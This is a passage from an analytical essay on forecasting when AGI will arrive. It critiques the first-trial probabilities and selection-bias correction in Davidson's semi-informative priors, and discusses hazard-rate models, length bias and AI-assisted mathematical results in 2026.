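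With one virtual success, the next year fails with probability (X + n − 1)/(X + n). Multiplying these probabilities over m years cancels almost every term and leaves (X + n − 1)/(X + n + m − 1). The chance of at least one success in the next m years is therefore

m/(X + n + m − 1)

Setting n to 0 and m to X − 1 gives exactly one-half, so a first-trial probability of 1/100 means an even chance of AGI within the first 99 years.

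With a first-trial probability of 1/300, the start date has little effect on the estimate. Moving it from 1956 to 2000 raises the chance of AGI by 2036 from 4.2% to 4.8%, because someone who expects a project to take centuries learns little from a few decades of failure. Davidson finds that the first-trial probability affects the result more than any other input.

### Four reference classes

Davidson estimates the first-trial probability from four reference classes, and describes all four arguments as fairly weak.

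| Reference class | First-trial probability | Davidson's view of the class |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build | Above 1/3000; conservatively 1/300, optimistically 1/50 | Most informative |
| Transformative technologies that scientific fields were trying to build in 2020 | Below 1/100, or below 1/300 on stricter assumptions | Weakly informative |
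| Developments that transformed work and society | Below 1/130 | Somewhat informative |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1/170 | Least informative |

He settles on a range from 1/1000 to 1/100, with 1/300 as his central estimate.

Two of these classes already partly account for unmet goals. The estimate for conjectures comes from the AI Impacts data, which include unresolved conjectures. The class of technologies under development in 2020 includes goals that will fail, and Davidson uses it to check for excessive optimism. If scientists are working on ten transformative technologies and a forecaster gives each a high chance of success every year, the forecaster must expect several revolutions per decade. But Davidson's limit of half a technology per decade is a judgement, not a count of past results.

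### Eleven successes

The most informative class is the one with the survivorship bias. In a supplement to the report, *Don’t rule out AGI in the first 100 years of trying*, Davidson lists these advances:

| Starting point | Result | Years |
|---|---|---|
| First commercial steam engine, 1712 | Steam supplies 80% of US power, 1860 | 148 |
| First solar panel, 1881 | Solar supplies 2.6% of the world's electricity, 2017 | 136 |
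| Role of DNA unknown, 1927 | Rapid sequencing and editing of DNA, 2020 | 93 |
| Lavoisier's definition of an element, 1789 | Mendeleev's periodic table, 1871 | 82 |
| Electrification begins in the US and Britain, 1880 | Electrification complete, 1960 | 80 |
| Electrons and quanta unknown, 1895 | Standard model of particle physics, 1970 | 75 |
| First general-purpose digital computer, 1945 | More than 3 billion internet users, 2015 | 70 |
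| No powered flight, 1900 | Moon landing and jumbo jet, 1969 | 69 |
| Infections treated mostly with folk remedies, 1900 | Most of today's classes of antibiotics, 1962 | 62 |
| Role of DNA unknown, 1927 | Link between DNA, RNA and proteins understood, 1957 | 30 |
| Strong nuclear force unknown, 1930 | Atomic bomb, 1945 | 15 |

The mean is 78 years and the median is 75. Davidson reasons that if AGI takes a similar time, its first-trial probability should be between 1/100 and 1/50.

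He then gives four reasons for a lower, conservative estimate. AGI may be harder than anything on the list. It may consist of thousands of specialised systems that need several separate breakthroughs. Researchers may be less likely to reach a goal they set in advance than to find something valuable by exploring. The fourth reason is that he chose the examples because they had succeeded, and left out many failed attempts that AGI might resemble more closely. For this last reason, he divides the first-trial probability by 3, which gives 1/300.

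The supplement does not show the steps between 1/50 and 1/300. If the selection cut takes the estimate from 1/100 to 1/300, the other three reasons together account for at most the remaining factor of 2, from 1/50 to 1/100.

The starting dates are also a problem, because few of the durations begin when someone posed the goal. One begins in 1712, when nobody was trying to supply 80% of the power of the United States because the country did not yet exist. In 1961, President Kennedy set the goal of a moon landing, only eight years before it happened. Counting from a time of general ignorance makes the durations longer, which offsets some of the survivorship bias, but nobody knows how much.

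### What the cut does to the forecast

The next table applies the formula to several first-trial probabilities. If nobody builds AGI in the last weeks of 2026, there will have been 70 failures by the end of that year, with ten years left until the end of 2036.

| First-trial probability | AGI by 2036, seen from the end of 2020 | AGI by 2036, seen from the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/50 | 12% | 7.8% |
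| 1/100 | 8.9% | 5.6% |
| 1/170 | 6.4% | 4.0% |
| 1/300 | 4.2% | 2.6% |
| 1/1000 | 1.5% | 0.9% |

The selection cut moves the forecast from the second row to the fourth. It divides the first-trial probability by 3 but only about halves the forecast for the next year, from 1 in 170 to 1 in 370, because both forecasters have also seen 70 failures.

These percentages are based on elapsed time alone, so they are far from a complete forecast. They would be the same if AI research had produced nothing since 1956. Davidson deliberately excludes AI's achievements and expects readers to adjust the prior for them.

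He also tries trials that reflect the growth of the field. One version counts each 1% increase in the total years of work by AI researchers as a trial, and another counts each 1% increase in the computing power used for the largest training run. As seen from 2020, the cut has a smaller proportional effect on these versions:

| Definition of a trial | AGI by 2036 with 1/100 | AGI by 2036 with 1/300 |
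|---|---|---|
| One calendar year | 8.9% | 4.2% |
| 1% more researcher-years | 13% | 7.9% |
| 1% more computing power, if the largest run costs $100 million by 2036 | 11% | 7.0% |
| 1% more computing power, if it costs $100 billion by 2036 | 20% | 13% |

The 1/100 and 1/300 in the column headings are first-trial probabilities when a trial is one calendar year, and Davidson converts them for the other definitions of a trial. The $100 million assumption is out of date, since training GPT-4 had cost OpenAI more than that by 2023. Combining several versions, he put the chance of AGI by 2036 at 8%, within a range of 1% to 18%. He calculated that the 8% would fall to 4.6% for readers who were sure that AGI would not arrive by 2025.

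### Does the factor of 3 have any data behind it?

*Don't rule out AGI in the first 100 years of trying* acknowledges that the ideal method would be to collect data on how often scientific fields achieve ambitious goals, but it relies on an "intuition pump" instead. The main report lists how often fields achieve such goals as a question for future research.

This assumption is easy to miss because the factor appears only in the supplement, while the main report says just that the conservative estimate tries to adjust for selection. *Review of "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2020), one of the academic reviews Davidson invited, begins by contrasting papers that state their key assumptions at the start with papers that scatter them throughout.

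Davidson thinks the bias is limited for two reasons. First, a trial counts only if a serious field made a sustained effort that year, and researchers would probably have given up on AGI if the work had been hopeless. Second, experts consider AGI feasible, which makes it more like the successes on his list than like an arbitrary failure.

Both reasons justify leaving some failures, such as perpetual motion machines, out of the comparison, but they don't show how often researchers achieve the goals that remain. Physicists have worked on fusion power since the 1950s and most of them consider it feasible, yet it still doesn't supply the electricity grid. Experts also planned the Fifth Generation project. A fair list would include every goal that had sustained effort and expert support, but Davidson's list includes only those that were achieved.

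The durations of the successes alone cannot correct for the missing unmet goals. When goals are very hard, the few that succeed take about half the available time on average. Davidson's eleven examples started an average of about 140 years before 2020, and half of that is 70 years. They took longer, 78 years on average, so correcting for right truncation gives a best-fitting hazard rate of zero. This is partly because three of the examples ended in 2015, 2017 and 2020, close to the date of the study. Without those three, the best estimate is about 1/360 a year, but its standard error is more than twice the estimate.

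We can instead work out how many unmet goals a factor of 3 implies. The eleven successes took 860 years in total. The next table adds unmet goals, each open for 140 years (the average for the listed examples), and divides the combined years by eleven.

| Unmet goals added | Estimated mean (years) | Increase over 78 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 78 | None |
| 6 | 155 | 2.0 times |
| 12 | 231 | 3.0 times |
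| 24 | 384 | 4.9 times |
| 50 | 715 | 9.1 times |

So Davidson's cut is about right if ambitious scientific fields have failed roughly as often as they have succeeded. If the unmet goals have been open for only 70 years on average, about 25 of them would justify the same cut.

The real AI goals give smaller or similar corrections. Of the 32 milestones in the 2016 expert survey, those that were met took 6.3 years on average, and including the others raises the estimate to 19 years, a factor of 3. Counting the disputed milestones as met reduces the factor to about 1.3. Adding household robots and RoboCup to the seven Fifth Generation aims raises the mean by a factor of 1.5. A factor of 3 looks reasonable for these lists, but most of their goals are much easier than AGI, and harder goals need a larger correction. In the 70-year model with all goals posed at once, the correction is a factor of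 about 3 if goals take 100 years on average and 9 if they take 300.

Reviewers of Davidson's report suggested other reference classes that would change the estimate. One was "crazy-hard ancient ambitions" such as immortality, teleportation, turning lead into gold cheaply and flying to the moon. Most of these are still unmet after thousands of years, so using this class would give a very low first-trial probability. The comparison would be unfair to AGI, though, because hardly anyone worked on those ambitions scientifically for most of that time. Davidson gives ancient years much less weight than modern ones for a similar reason. Reviewers also suggested using the time from the first idea of a technology to its realisation, as with flight from the ancient Greeks to the Wright brothers. That class has the same flaw as the original list, because it includes only technologies that someone eventually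 built.

A forecaster who doesn't know how much to cut the first-trial probability can spread the weight over several values. Suppose 1/100 (no cut), 1/300 (a cut by a factor of 3) and 1/1000 (a factor of 10) start with equal weight. Seventy years of failure are less likely under the higher probabilities, so by the end of 2026 the weights become 25%, 35% and 40%. The combined chance of AGI by 2036 is then 2.7%, almost the same as for 1/300 alone. A factor of 3 is therefore a sensible middle value if the plausible factors run from 1 to 10.

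### Learning the rate from a full list of goals

A forecaster whose list includes unmet goals doesn't need to lower the estimate separately to correct for selection. The forecaster can take the number of goals met, d, and the exposure, T, from the list and combine them with an initial guess about the hazard rate.

A convenient way to express the guess is a gamma distribution, here describing which hazard rates are plausible. It has two parameters, a and b, and its mean is a/b. One can think of a as a number of imaginary successes and b as the imaginary years it took to get them. With a constant hazard rate λ, the probability of the observed record is proportional to λ^d × e^(−λT). Multiplying this by the gamma distribution gives another gamma distribution, with parameters a + d and b + T. The new mean rate is

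(a + d)/(b + T)

The invented list of ten goals has five successes in 343 years of exposure. Suppose the forecaster starts with one imaginary success in 100 years, a rate of 1%:

(1 + 5)/(100 + 343) = 6/443

This is 1.35% a year, or about 1 in 74. Counting only the five successes and their 134 years gives 6/234, or 1 in 39. Leaving out the unmet goals nearly doubles the rate, even though the initial guess lowers it.

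The initial guess matters less as the list of goals grows. If the forecaster starts with one imaginary success in 300 years instead of 100, the estimate from all ten goals is 1 in 107. A threefold difference between the guesses changes the estimate by a factor of less than 1.5. Davidson has no such data for his first-trial probability, so a threefold difference in that guess would remain in full in his prior.

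When a is 1, the gamma method is the same as Davidson's framework with one virtual success, except that time is continuous instead of divided into yearly trials. After n years of failure, the chance of meeting a goal in the next m years is m/(b + n + m), which is Davidson's formula with b in place of X − 1.

### Goals of unequal difficulty

The calculation above assumes that all goals, including AGI, have the same hazard rate. After the ten goals, the forecaster has six successes, counting both real and imaginary ones, and is quite confident about that rate, so seventy years without AGI lower the estimate only from 1 in 74 to 1 in 86. The forecaster should not be so confident, because a dictation machine and AGI are obviously not equally hard.

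Davidson likewise argues that a forecaster should use many virtual successes only if the items in a reference class are similar to one another and closely linked to AGI. Fewer are appropriate if the items vary or if several classes seem relevant.

A better model gives each goal its own hazard rate and uses the list to learn how those rates vary. Suppose the rates follow a gamma distribution with a = 1, which allows for a wide mix of easy and hard goals. The share of goals still unmet after t years is then

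b/(b + t)

The best-fitting b for all ten goals is about 54, which is also the median duration in years. For the five successes alone, it is about 20. In Davidson's terms, the first-trial probability is 1/55 with the full list and 1/21 without the unmet goals.

The next table shows the chance of meeting an eleventh goal within ten years if it has already been open for 70 years. The ten goals are invented, so the figures illustrate the method and are not evidence about AGI.

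| Model | Successes only | All ten goals |
|---|---|---|
| Every goal has the same rate | 17.7% | 10.9% |
| Each goal has its own rate | 10.0% | 7.5% |

The forecasts are lower in the second row because, after 70 years of failure, the eleventh goal is more likely to be one of the hard ones. A goal's own long record partly corrects a prior that was too optimistic, so leaving out the other unmet goals causes less error here. This is also why Davidson's cut by a factor of 3 only halves his forecast.

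Even this model assumes that AGI is a random draw from the same mixture of goals. A forecaster who thinks AGI is harder than most of these goals can increase b. Tripling b to 161 lowers the last figure in the table from 7.5% to 4.1%, but the choice of three is a judgement, just like Davidson's factor.

### A weight on "never"

All the priors so far imply that researchers will eventually build AGI if they keep trying. Davidson also considers the possibility that AGI is impossible, and his central estimate gives this an initial weight of 10%. He thinks the probability should be small because the human brain shows that general intelligence can exist, although this doesn't prove that a computer can have it.

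This weight must grow with each year of failure, because failure is certain if AGI is impossible. If the initial weight is w, and S is the chance of having no AGI by now if it is possible, the new weight is

w/(w + (1 − w) × S)

With one virtual success, S is (X − 1)/(X + n − 1). For a first-trial probability of 1/100 and 64 failures, it is 99/163, or 61%, so an initial weight of 20% grows to 29%. Davidson calculates the effect as seen from 2020:

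| First-trial probability | AGI by 2036, no weight on "impossible" | AGI by 2036, initial weight of 20% | Weight on "impossible" in 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/10 | 18% | 5.9% | 67% |
| 1/50 | 12% | 7.9% | 37% |
| 1/100 | 8.9% | 6.3% | 29% |
| 1/300 | 4.2% | 3.2% | 23% |
| 1/1000 | 1.5% | 1.2% | 21% |

Beyond a certain point, raising the initial probability of AGI lowers the forecast. Someone who gave AGI a 1 in 10 chance in the first year has to explain 64 years without it, and the easiest explanation is that AGI is impossible. Davidson takes this as a strong reason to keep the first-trial probability below 1/20.

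Giving "never" an initial weight of 20% lowers the forecast for the ten years after the end of 2026. It falls from 5.6% to 3.9% with a first-trial probability of 1/100, and from 2.6% to 2.0% with 1/300. The selection cut from 1/100 to 1/300 therefore lowers the forecast more than the 20% weight on "never" does.

The two corrections can also overlap. The failures Davidson left out of his list presumably include some impossible goals. A forecaster who makes a large selection cut because of those goals and then adds a weight on impossibility for the same reason counts them twice. A cleaner approach is to use the selection cut for slow goals and the separate weight for impossible ones.

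### Counting AGI's own record once

AGI's 70 years without success belong in the forecast, but a forecaster can easily count them twice. In Davidson's formula, virtual failures and real ones have the same effect. Someone who starts at 1/10 and sees ten failures has the same beliefs as someone who starts at 1/20 and sees none.

The first-trial probability has to reflect only what someone could have judged before the work began. Suppose a forecaster would have chosen 1/100 in 1956. Seventy failures lower the yearly chance to 1/170, which gives 5.6% for the next ten years. If the forecaster instead starts from 1/170 because AI has been disappointingly slow, and then enters the 70 failures as well, this counts the failures twice and lowers the ten-year estimate to 4.0%.

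A list of goals can also lead a forecaster to count AGI's record twice. If AGI is on the list as an open goal, the exposure T already includes its 70 years, and updating the resulting prior on AGI's record adds them again. In the model where every goal has the same rate, this lowers the ten-year forecast from 10.9% to 9.7%. The error is larger with a short list or a weak prior, because 70 extra years then make more difference. The forecaster can avoid it by leaving AGI off the list and updating on its record afterwards.

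Removing AGI from the list of goals may not be enough if the list still contains goals that AGI depends on. For example, a program that can perform virtually any cognitive task must have robust common sense. If robust common sense is still an unmet goal, every year without it must also be a year without AGI, so the two records largely overlap. Treating them as independent evidence makes the forecast too pessimistic.

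Goals from outside AI avoid this overlap. Davidson suggests that future research collect predictions of transformative technologies from about 1850 to 1920 that seemed highly ambitious at the time, and count how many came true. If researchers chose the predictions from old publications without regard to the outcome, the list would include the failures that his eleven examples leave out. Its goals would also predate the Dartmouth conference, so a forecaster could use it to set the first-trial probability and then count AGI's own 70 years without success only once.

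## Can a record of unmet goals make AI progress look too slow?

Adding unmet goals to a milestone base rate lowers the estimated pace of progress, possibly by too much. People tend to remember hard problems because nobody has solved them. Researchers may also be working much faster now than in most of the years on the record. And one advance can meet several goals at once, so a long list may hold less evidence than its length suggests.

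### Famous problems tend to be old

Suppose researchers pose eleven goals every year. Ten are easy and take two years each, and one is hard and takes 40. The average goal takes about 5.5 years. But once this has gone on for 40 years, 20 easy goals and 40 hard ones are open at any time, because the hard ones stay open longer. Two-thirds of the goals on a list of open goals would therefore be hard, and the goals on the list would take an average of about 27 years from start to finish.

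Statisticians call this length-biased sampling. The chance that a case enters the sample is proportional to how long it lasts. The sample average therefore equals the mean of the squared durations divided by the mean duration. If the hazard rate is constant, this average is twice the true mean.

The way an analyst counts exposure can make the error much worse. The 60 open goals have been open for a combined 820 years, and researchers will meet 11 of them over the next year. If the analyst counts from when each goal was posed, the exposure is about 875 years and the estimated mean is 80 years. Counting only from the day of the list gives about 55 years of exposure and an estimate of 5 years, which is close to the true mean. The earlier years don't belong in the calculation, because any goal that researchers met during them could not have made the list.

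Real problems also gain fame by staying unsolved. In 1946 Erdős asked how many pairs in a set of points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Bloom recounts in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) that Erdős first offered $300 for an answer in 1982 and had raised the prize to $500 by 1995. If someone had settled the question in 1950, the answer would probably be a minor theorem today.

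The seven Fifth Generation aims are largely free of this bias because the planners wrote them down in 1981, but household robots are subject to it because they are among the first unmet AI goals that people think of. Adding them to the seven aims raised the estimated mean from 28 years to 37, and some of that increase may be due to their fame. Thring described his household robot in a magazine series about life in 1984, so a fairer test would follow every prediction in the series, including those that came true so soon that people forgot them.

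The objection is therefore correct about lists that people compile from memory. But analysts don't need to return to lists of achievements, because they can fix the problem by using old documents or by starting the count when the list was made.

### A hazard rate that changes with the calendar

A hazard rate can depend on a goal's age, for example if each problem gets easier as specialists build up results about it. It can also depend on the calendar year, for example if faster computers make old and new goals easier at the same time.

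Pooling all the exposure hides a change of either kind. In a hypothetical example, researchers pose 100 goals at the start of 1966. The hazard rate is 1% a year through 2025 and 10% a year after that.

| Period (invented data) | Goals met | Exposure (years) | Rate per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1966–2025 | 45 | 4,500 | 1.0% |
| 2026–2027 | 10 | 100 | 10% |
| Whole record | 55 | 4,600 | 1.2% |

At the end of 2027, a forecaster who uses the rate for the whole record gives each remaining goal an 11% chance of being met within ten years. If the new rate continues, the true chance is 63%. The forecaster's figure is lower because it mostly reflects the sixty slow years, before researchers began meeting goals faster.

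A Kaplan–Meier curve doesn't solve this, because it arranges successes by the age of the goal. If all the goals date from the same year, age and calendar year rise together, so an analyst can't separate their effects. With goals from different years, the analyst can separate them, because a change in 2026 would appear at age 60 for goals from 1966 but at age 20 for goals from 2006. The analyst can then calculate a rate for each calendar period. Keeping unmet goals in the count avoids the false speed-up that truncation creates.

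The drawback is that the latest period contains few successes. Ten successes in 100 years of exposure give a 95% interval of about 5% to 18% a year. In this example, even the low end is nearly five times the old rate, but two successes instead of ten would be much weaker evidence.

### Three old conjectures resolved in 2026

The clearest recent sign of such a change is in mathematics. In 2026, AI systems helped resolve three conjectures that had been open for at least 80 years.

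| Conjecture | Posed | Resolved | Age (years) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit distance | 1946 | May 2026 | 80 | False |
| Jacobian | 1939 | July 2026 | 87 | False in three or more dimensions, open in two |
| Riemann hypothesis | 1859 | November 2026 | 167 | True |

Erdős conjectured that the largest possible number of pairs exactly one unit apart among n points grows only slightly faster than n. OpenAI (2026) announced that an internal general-purpose model had disproved this by constructing sets of n points with at least n^(1+δ) such pairs, for a fixed δ above zero. The mathematician Will Sawin then showed that δ can be 0.014. Before OpenAI's result, nobody had substantially improved on Erdős's construction in 80 years.

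The Jacobian conjecture is that a function built from polynomials can be reversed everywhere if it can be reversed near every point. On 20 July Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a counterexample found by the company's model Claude Fable. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) checked it independently by computer in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*. Tao explains in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) why a blind search was unlikely to find it. The function's three polynomials have only 360 coefficients to adjust, but they must satisfy more than 1,300 equations.

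Alpöge released the proof of the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November as 17 million lines of Lean code. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities, who maintain the language and its main mathematics library, certified the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They had confirmed that the code proves the right statement and had run it through several independent proof checkers.

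The three conjectures took 111 years on average to resolve, but that figure is a poor guide to how long conjectures last, since these results made news partly because the problems were old. The dates of the results are more informative. The problems were 80, 87 and 167 years old, yet all three were resolved within a span of about six months, which would be odd if age were what mattered. The newsletter writer Alberto lists three more conjectures from the run of AI results that July, aged 30, 50 and 153. A hazard rate that rises with calendar year explains this pattern much better than one that depends on a problem's age.

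The Riemann hypothesis also shows how a long record of failure can mislead. In August, *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (Anthropic, 2026) reported that Claude had tried and failed to prove the hypothesis, although it had improved a related result. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* said the problem was "no closer to being solved than it was a week ago". *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that forecasts on Metaculus put the proof in the 2040s as late as July and at about 2035 just before the announcement. Some of those forecasts were probably stale, but hardly anyone expected a proof in 2026. The AI Impacts rate of 0.6% a year would have done no better, since it gives an open conjecture the same chance in 2026 as in 1926.

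People can also overreact to a success. Mowshowitz relays that the market price for P versus NP being resolved before 2028 rose from 5% to more than 50% in about a week. He thinks 5% was too low but calls the jump an overreaction.

### What a list from 2000 shows

A forecaster who looks only at the year's successes repeats the mistake of survivorship bias. OpenAI tested its model on a collection of Erdős problems, but in its announcement it described one success and didn't report how many problems the model failed to solve. Alberto quotes Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, as saying in August that the company had tried other major problems without success.

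Some groups publish their failures along with their successes. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* reports that Tao and three colleagues tried AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that improves computer programs by trial and selection, on 67 problems. It beat the best known result on 23, matched it on 36 and fell short on the other eight. Most of the improvements were small. The far lower success rate in the Aletheia sweep shows how much the rate depends on which problems are chosen.

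To measure the hazard rate for goals, however, we only need to know which problems were on the list and when they were solved, not how many attempts failed. The seven Millennium Prize Problems make a good list because the Clay Mathematics Institute chose them in 2000 and offered $1 million for each. By the end of 2025, mathematicians had solved one, the Poincaré conjecture. In September 2026, an internal OpenAI model settled the problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* noted that this was only the second of the seven to be solved. The third to be solved was the Riemann hypothesis.

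| Period | Problems solved | Exposure (years) | Rate per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2000 to December 2025 | 1 | 156 | 0.6% |
| January to early December 2026 | 2 | 5.3 | 38% |

The earlier rate is almost the same as the one AI Impacts found for conjectures in general. At that rate, the chance of two or more solutions in 2026 was below 1 in 1,000, and the chance of at least one such year in 27 was still only one or two in a hundred. The institute chose famous problems that had survived unsolved, but counting only from 2000 keeps their earlier history from distorting the rate.

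Two successes are still too few to tell how high the new rate is. The lower end of a 95% interval is about 5% a year, and the upper end is too high to be useful.

A burst of successes also may not last. Bloom suggests that people missed the unit distance result because finding it required someone to work seriously on the problem, try to disprove what Erdős believed, persist with an unpromising approach and know a distant branch of number theory. AI models are unusually persistent and can draw on wide knowledge, so they may quickly solve the old problems that suit these strengths and then slow down.

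Suppose 100 problems are open and a new method suits 20 of them. Researchers solve those 20 at a hazard rate of 50% a year, while the rate for the other 80 stays at 1%. They solve about nine problems in the first year but fewer than two in the fifth. A forecaster who assumed that researchers would keep solving the same share of the remaining problems as in the first year would expect about 60 solutions within ten years, but the actual number would be about 27.

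It is unclear how far this applies to mathematics in 2026. After the unit distance result, Gowers wrote that he was relieved it was a disproof, because he could imagine a computer finding a counterexample by trying many things and getting lucky, while a proof would have seemed to require a major new idea. The Riemann result is a proof, and it came three months after a failed attempt, so the range of problems within AI's reach has been growing. Mowshowitz also quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who points out that people had named the Riemann hypothesis in advance as a warning sign of dangerously advanced AI. This makes the result harder to dismiss than the solution of a problem that became interesting only once AI had solved it.

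*Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!* (Marcus, 2026) disputes the more dramatic readings, arguing that the proof required extensive guidance from an exceptional mathematician over several months and doesn't show that AGI has arrived. This is a fair objection to claims about autonomy, but it matters less for the hazard rate, which measures how often people meet goals with whatever tools they have.

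### How widespread is the acceleration?

Benchmark results also point to faster progress. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) tested how well several possible trends predicted later results on four measures of AI capability, and found strong evidence of acceleration on three. The best explanation was a change around 2024, when developers introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. These models started from a higher level than other models and improved roughly two to three times as fast.

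The fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no acceleration. Models get five attempts to submit working code, without outside tools, and developers had not focused on this setting in recent training. Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so the test could have missed a change.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, uses a different measure in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It records how long each task takes a human expert, then estimates the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. This length has grown exponentially since 2019, with no sign of slowing. METR's tests no longer work well for the strongest models, because estimates above 16 hours are unreliable.

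Each time the length of tasks AI can complete doubles, more tasks come within reach, whether they were first posed in 1960 or last year. A forecaster who gives early years as much weight as recent ones will therefore underestimate progress, even if the doubling time stays constant.

It is less clear whether the same is true of goals such as household robots. Epoch AI warns that its three accelerating measures mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, so developers can train models on enormous numbers of problems and reward correct solutions. Most of METR's tasks likewise involve software and have clear instructions. METR found that models do worse on messier tasks, and that their performance drops substantially when their work is scored as a whole instead of by an automatic test.

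Progress is not necessarily slow in other areas, where METR found similar exponential trends but at very different levels. It expects the time horizon to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks. A forecaster could reasonably assume a rising hazard rate for many kinds of goals and still expect the messier ones to take longer. The recent rate for mathematical conjectures should not be applied to a football match, where the result is easy to check but every full trial takes ninety minutes.

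### Goals that depend on the same advance

The usual estimates treat each goal as separate evidence. If one invention meets ten goals, however, the ten successes may tell a forecaster little more than one would. A common correction uses the average correlation between the outcomes, r, to calculate how many independent cases n related cases are worth:

effective number = n/(1 + (n − 1) × r)

| Correlation between goals | Independent cases that ten goals are worth |
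|---|---|
| 0 | 10 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 |
| 0.3 | 2.7 |
| 0.4 | 2.2 |
| 1 | 1 |

Ten successes with a correlation of 0.3 to 0.4 between them give only as much evidence as two or three independent ones. Among the revived Fifth Generation aims, picture understanding, translation and conversation all came from neural networks, so they aren't independent successes. If the seven aims count as only three independent cases, the average is still 28 years, but the 95% interval for the mean widens from 15–69 years to 12–134 years.

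The mathematical results of 2026 are closely connected too. Mowshowitz reports that Alpöge's own timeline for the Riemann proof begins with a result that OpenAI announced on 6 October and ends on 16 November. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that, on the day Alpöge released the proof, he and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University also announced a stronger solution to the Navier–Stokes problem. Alpöge had also announced the Jacobian counterexample.

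*Stellar Colosseum* (2026) describes a system built on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro that found the main structure of OpenAI's unit distance solution without internet access, so the ability is not limited to one model. This makes OpenAI's result less likely to have been a lucky accident. But it does not count as a second independent success, because the team chose the problem after OpenAI had announced that it was solvable.

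The evidence for a surge is weaker if the two Millennium problems solved in 2026 were not independent. If they count as a single event, the 95% interval for that year's rate starts at about 0.5%, just below the earlier rate of 0.6%. The list alone would then be compatible with no lasting change, and the case for a higher rate would depend more on the benchmark trends and on the number of other conjectures that AI helped to resolve.

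Unmet goals are weaker evidence of slow progress when they depend on the same missing advance. Suppose ten goals have each been open for 50 years. If they are independent and each has a 1% chance of being met per year, the probability that all ten are still unmet is only 0.7%, so the record looks like strong evidence for a lower rate. If all ten depend on a single advance that has a 1% chance of arriving per year, the probability is 61% and the record is unsurprising. Household robots and RoboCup may depend on some of the same advances in robot control. If so, treating their combined 91 years of exposure as independent overstates the evidence that such goals are hard.

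Dependence between goals makes both successes and failures less informative, so it doesn't show that progress is faster than the record suggests. But it does change the range of outcomes a forecaster should expect. In both versions of the ten-goal example, an average of about four goals are met within 50 years. The actual number will probably be close to four if the goals are independent, but it will be either zero or ten if they share an obstacle.
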